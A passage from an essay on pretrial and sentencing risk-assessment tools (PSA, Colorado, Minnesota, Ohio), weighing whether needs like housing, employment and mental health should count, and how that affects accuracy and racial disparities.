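The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts used statewide in Kentucky, Arizona, New Jersey and Utah by 2019, has no questions about jobs, housing, addiction or mental health. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists its nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, past misdemeanour convictions, past felony convictions, past convictions for violence, missed court dates in the last two years, missed court dates before that, and any past sentence to jail or prison.

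According to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), the developers used about 750,000 cases to explore hundreds of factors, including needs such as employment, residence, drug use and mental health. They found that answers from interviews did not improve predictions of missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Among released defendants in their data, the rate of new criminal activity rose from 10% at the lowest score to 55% at the highest. They also reported that defendants in the same category failed at similar rates whatever their race or sex.

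On this evidence, leaving out the needs does not make predictions worse. But the records came from nearly 300 jurisdictions, and a question that counties ask differently may predict badly in the combined data even if it predicts well within each county. The developers of Colorado's 2012 pretrial tool, whose data the PSA's developers also used, included needs. Their tool gave up to 22 of its 82 points for having no phone, not owning or renting a home, not contributing to housing costs, and having had mental health treatment.

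*Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study* (Terranova and Ward, 2020) tested the tool on 3,386 cases and found an AUC of only 0.58 for predicting a new arrest or missed court date. According to a press account of the research in Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *New study finds Colorado pretrial tool widens racial disparities in jails*, the tool also scored Black people higher than white people whose odds of failure were nearly the same, and overestimated the risk posed by homeless people. Colorado's 21st Judicial District withdrew bond guidelines that relied partly on the score, citing a letter from the American Civil Liberties Union in its *Order Vacating Administrative Order 2018-01 (Bond Guidelines)*.

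Terranova and Ward then piloted a revised tool on 3,757 released defendants. Its AUC was 0.65, meaningfully better than the old tool and a version that needed no interview, so some interview answers seem to help prediction in Colorado. After checking the pilot version's errors for each group, they dropped two more items, past arrests for violence and how long the defendant had lived at the current address. The version they recommend has no questions about phones, housing or mental health, but it gives two of its 20 points for being neither in work nor in education.

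In a further test, the recommended version's errors were similar by race and sex. They still differed more by residential status than by race or sex, though less than before. Deleting the housing questions may not close that gap, because homelessness affects other answers too. Someone who sleeps on the street is visible to police for more of the day and will probably have more arrests to score.

Virginia also removed housing from its pretrial tool but kept employment. The original tool counted it against defendants if they had lived at their current address for less than a year. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) Instruction Manual* (2021) still lists employment and drug abuse among the factors, but not residence.

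### More weight on the criminal record

If developers delete a need and re-estimate the weights, factors correlated with it take on part of its influence. Jobless defendants often have longer criminal records, so dropping joblessness from the score gives convictions more weight. Critics of police and prosecutors will not consider that added weight an improvement. Keeping the old weights, as the Dutch services did with OxRec, causes other errors.

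In Colorado, items about the person's record with police, courts and prisons supplied 56 of the old tool's 82 points, or 68%. In the recommended version, they supply 17 of 20, or 85%. Six of those 17 points are for past arrests, whether or not they led to a conviction.

The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* makes this objection to the PSA and similar tools. It cites research by Butler and colleagues in which tools that relied mostly on fixed items increased racial and gender bias. On the federal PCRA, an 18-point scale, Black people in Skeem and Lowenkamp's matched sample scored about 1.1 points higher than white people, and criminal history accounted for two-thirds of that gap. As a rough estimate, keeping only the nine criminal history points would cut the gap to about 0.7 points, but because the scale would be half as long, the gap would grow from 6% of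 the scale to 8%.

In *Minnesota Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study*, Medhanie, Hoheisel and colleagues (2023) examined 6,198 cases from the 82 counties that use the state's tool. The tool added points for every past conviction without limit, and one defendant scored 238. Defendants counted as failing if they missed court or committed a new crime that led to a conviction. For Black and Native American defendants, the tool predicted failure no better than guessing, or only slightly better. Among Black defendants, 36% of those rated lower risk failed, compared with 34% of those rated higher risk.

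A committee of judges and officials asked for the "most predictive, least-biased" tool. The researchers considered 56 possible factors, built the most accurate combination they could, and then removed factors that predicted less well for one racial group than for another.

| Version | AUC, white defendants | Black defendants | Native American defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
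| First revision: number of convictions, missed-court warrants, pending case, work or school | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Second revision: current supervision instead of convictions | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The researchers first removed the number of past convictions because it contributed to the poor predictions for Black defendants. When they repeated the selection without it, being under supervision emerged as a predictor, so another product of the justice system partly replaced convictions. They then removed warrants for missing court because these predicted less well for Native American defendants. The three remaining items were a pending case (8 points), being out of work and school (6) and current supervision (4). Medhanie and colleagues found this version more accurate than the old tool and free of significant differences by race or gender, and the state's Judicial Council approved it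 in January 2023.

Minnesota set out to reduce racial bias, and it removed convictions from its risk score and gave a third of the points to an item that depends partly on employers. But it defines that item more leniently than the LSI-R does, giving no points to anyone who receives public income assistance, while the LSI-R counts reliance on such assistance as a risk.

"Free of significant differences" is a limited finding. In the second revision, the AUCs for white and Black people still differed by 0.05, though this could have been due to chance. Like the other audits, the test also could not detect prejudice among employers.

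*Advancing pretrial assessments* also supports keeping items that can change. It describes a tool, built with data on 28,147 defendants, that combines these items with fixed ones and was more accurate than the PSA and the Virginia and Ohio tools. But some of that lead may come from local data rather than the needs, because a new tool has an advantage where it was developed. Wang and colleagues found that formulas lose accuracy when moved from one place to another. In Kentucky, formulas trained on local data predicted better than the PSA, whose predictions of new crime were poorly calibrated at higher scores.

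Removing housing and mental health from pretrial tools seems to reduce their accuracy only slightly. The evidence on employment is more mixed. Whether racial gaps shrink depends heavily on which parts of the criminal record remain. These results do not transfer directly to sentencing, because pretrial tools also predict missed court dates and cover only the time until a case ends.

### Scores that people cannot lower

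RNR's defenders also object that deleting the needs brings back the main drawback of second-generation tools, which is that people cannot lower their scores by changing. A PSA score can fall as the defendant gets older or as a missed court date passes the two-year mark, but finding a job or finishing drug treatment does not lower it.

The case for dropping needs from risk scores is much stronger at bail than at parole. A judge usually decides on bail within days of an arrest, which is too soon for anyone to have completed a programme. A parole board may consider a prisoner of 32 who committed his crime at 22, and a score based only on his record at 22 would ignore everything he has done since.

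The other half of the objection is that officials have no reason to help if the form leaves out needs. This is easier to answer, because staff can record a need without scoring it, as they do with homelessness in Quebec. But under RNR, agencies are supposed to give intensive services to people with high risk scores. A homeless man with a drug problem and no criminal record would score low on a tool like the PSA, and might get nothing. RNR's defenders would normally say that low-risk people are better left alone, but he may look low risk only because the tool omits drug use and housing. An agency could avoid this problem by offering him a flat because he is homeless, whatever his score.

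### Recording the reason

An agency could improve the questions instead of deleting them. The form could ask why the last job or tenancy ended, with separate answers for a closure, an employer's refusal and the person's own conduct. Staff could note the source of each answer, such as a dismissal letter, an eviction order or the client's word, and let the client read and correct the form. The file would then at least include the kitchen porter's explanation of his changed shifts.

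No one appears to have tested whether such a form improves accuracy or narrows the gaps between groups. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a form that correctly identified the 20 rejected workers would cut their score from 42.5% to their true risk of 20%, and raise the score of the other 60 unemployed people to 50%.

If officers took people's word for it, and half of the other 60 also said that nobody would hire them, the "refused" category would contain 50 people, of whom 19 (38%) would reoffend. The new question would then have helped the 20 rejected workers very little.

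The form's value therefore depends on checking the answers, which is hard. Terranova and Ward found only poor to moderate agreement between defendants' answers and official records, and they stopped scoring self-reported past problems with alcohol or drugs. Official records can also be wrong. Officers could often find paperwork for a dismissal or an eviction, but an applicant who never hears back has no paperwork to show. The form would thus work best for lost jobs and homes, while the best evidence of discrimination concerns applications that employers and landlords turned down.

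Letting people correct the form helps when an entry is false, and would fit the duty of accuracy that Canada's Supreme Court enforced in Ewert's case. It does not help a man who is unemployed because employers rejected him for his name, since the entry recording him as unemployed is accurate.

An agency should not automatically subtract his points for unemployment, because being out of work may have raised his risk whatever the cause. For two or three years, it could record why people are out of work without scoring the reasons, then give refused applicants a separate weight only if they reoffended less than other unemployed people.

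### Keeping needs out of custody decisions

Another option is to use needs to guide services but base custody decisions only on other factors, such as the offence and the criminal record. Some American states already do something like this. Van Eijk (2020), in *Inclusion and Exclusion Through Risk-Based Justice*, reports that they use risk tools at sentencing only to choose among sanctions outside prison, and that some expressly forbid using the tools to set the length of a prison term. Youth courts use needs assessments to choose services, not to decide sentences.

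Van Eijk argues that a separation at one stage can fail if the same facts count at another. Ohio has separate tools for up to ten points in a case, and at least three of them cover employment. The pretrial tool also covers residential stability, the community supervision tool also covers education, finances and neighbourhood problems, and the prison intake tool also covers education and finances. In Wisconsin, staff can assess the same adult with COMPAS five times between sentencing and re-entry.

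Suppose police in Ohio arrest a man who has a steady job but moves between friends' flats. The pretrial tool gives him points for unstable housing, and the judge keeps him in jail. Six weeks later his employer has replaced him. If he then gets a community sentence, the next tool adds points for unemployment that resulted from his detention. Van Eijk writes that "risk assessment produces its own risk factors at a later moment." She adds that it is unclear how assessors take account of needs that earlier decisions created.

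A court that excludes needs at sentencing but not at bail may still let them affect the sentence indirectly. Van Eijk cites American research in which defendants detained before trial were more likely to go to prison, and for longer, than others with similar charges and records. Factors the researchers could not measure may explain part of that difference, but Dobbie, Goldin and Yang's natural experiment found that detention made convictions more likely.

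Judges can also learn about needs without any score. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which explains the PSA to courts, notes that judges typically see details of a defendant's employment, housing, mental health and substance use alongside it. An item deleted from the formula no longer adds points, but a judge who thinks jobless people are dangerous can still act on that belief. In the Netherlands, sentencing and treatment were even less separate, because OxRec informed both the advice to the court and the treatment plan.

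Two changes would make the separation firmer. Courts could decide on custody before they receive the needs assessment. Agencies could also score employment as it stood at the time of arrest, as the Colorado and Virginia tools do, so that a job lost in jail would not count later in the same case. The second change would not help a man who was still out of work because of the first detention when police arrested him again a year later.

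Van Eijk would go further and base no decision about liberty on risk scores. People can lose their jobs, homes and relationships when they are detained, and services must then repair that damage before they can improve anything. She doubts that services can repair it, because programmes in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands mostly teach thinking and life skills and seldom provide a job or a flat. RNR's defenders can reply that such courses have the best evidence for reducing reoffending, which is true, but people who complete them still need somewhere to live.

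Her analysis is conceptual, and she acknowledges that there is little evidence on what happens when agencies combine these uses. The Dutch study by van Wingerden and colleagues is mildly reassuring, since people rated high risk did not get more controlling sentences. Abolition is also open to the usual objection that judges would fall back on intuition. A short tool that leaves out needs avoids that problem, but it would still have to be tested on people facing sentence, and it would put more weight on the criminal record.

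### Measuring what institutions provide

Hannah-Moffat argues that criminal justice processes can themselves be risk factors. If so, institutions could be assessed as well as people. A probation service could publish how many clients have a recorded drug problem, how many treatment places exist and how long people wait for one. It could publish similar figures for flats that clients can afford and local jobs open to people with convictions.

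Suppose an office records a drug problem for 300 clients and can offer 90 treatment places a year. At most 30% of them can start treatment that year, so a judge can learn very little about any one of them from "has not completed treatment". Figures like these would also help explain why so few Native American men in federal prisons had the programme credits that lower a PATTERN score. Van Eijk notes that American prisons may not offer the programmes their policies promise.

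No jurisdiction seems to have made such measures a regular part of risk assessment, so their effect on reoffending or on racial gaps is unknown. But research in Kentucky shows that comparing institutions can reveal sources of disparity that an audit of a tool's items cannot. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson, who found that racial disparity in pretrial release seemed to increase with the use of the nine-item PSA. Within the same county, however, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. Judges in different counties had applied the scores differently, and the counties that released more people presumably had more white defendants.

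Local measures could do harm if an agency added them to individual scores. A man would then score higher because his town has no clinic, much as OxRec raised people's scores for living in a poor neighbourhood. It would be safer to put the measures in a report on the agency, or in a note to the judge that no treatment place was available. RNR's defenders can fairly say that a shortage of treatment does not make an untreated addict any less likely to reoffend, but it does weaken the case for punishing him for missing a course he could not join.

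Counting vacancies would also miss discrimination, since a town can have plenty of jobs but few employers willing to hire anyone with a record. A probation service could measure this by commissioning matched applications to local firms, as Pager did in Milwaukee, and repeating the test every few years.
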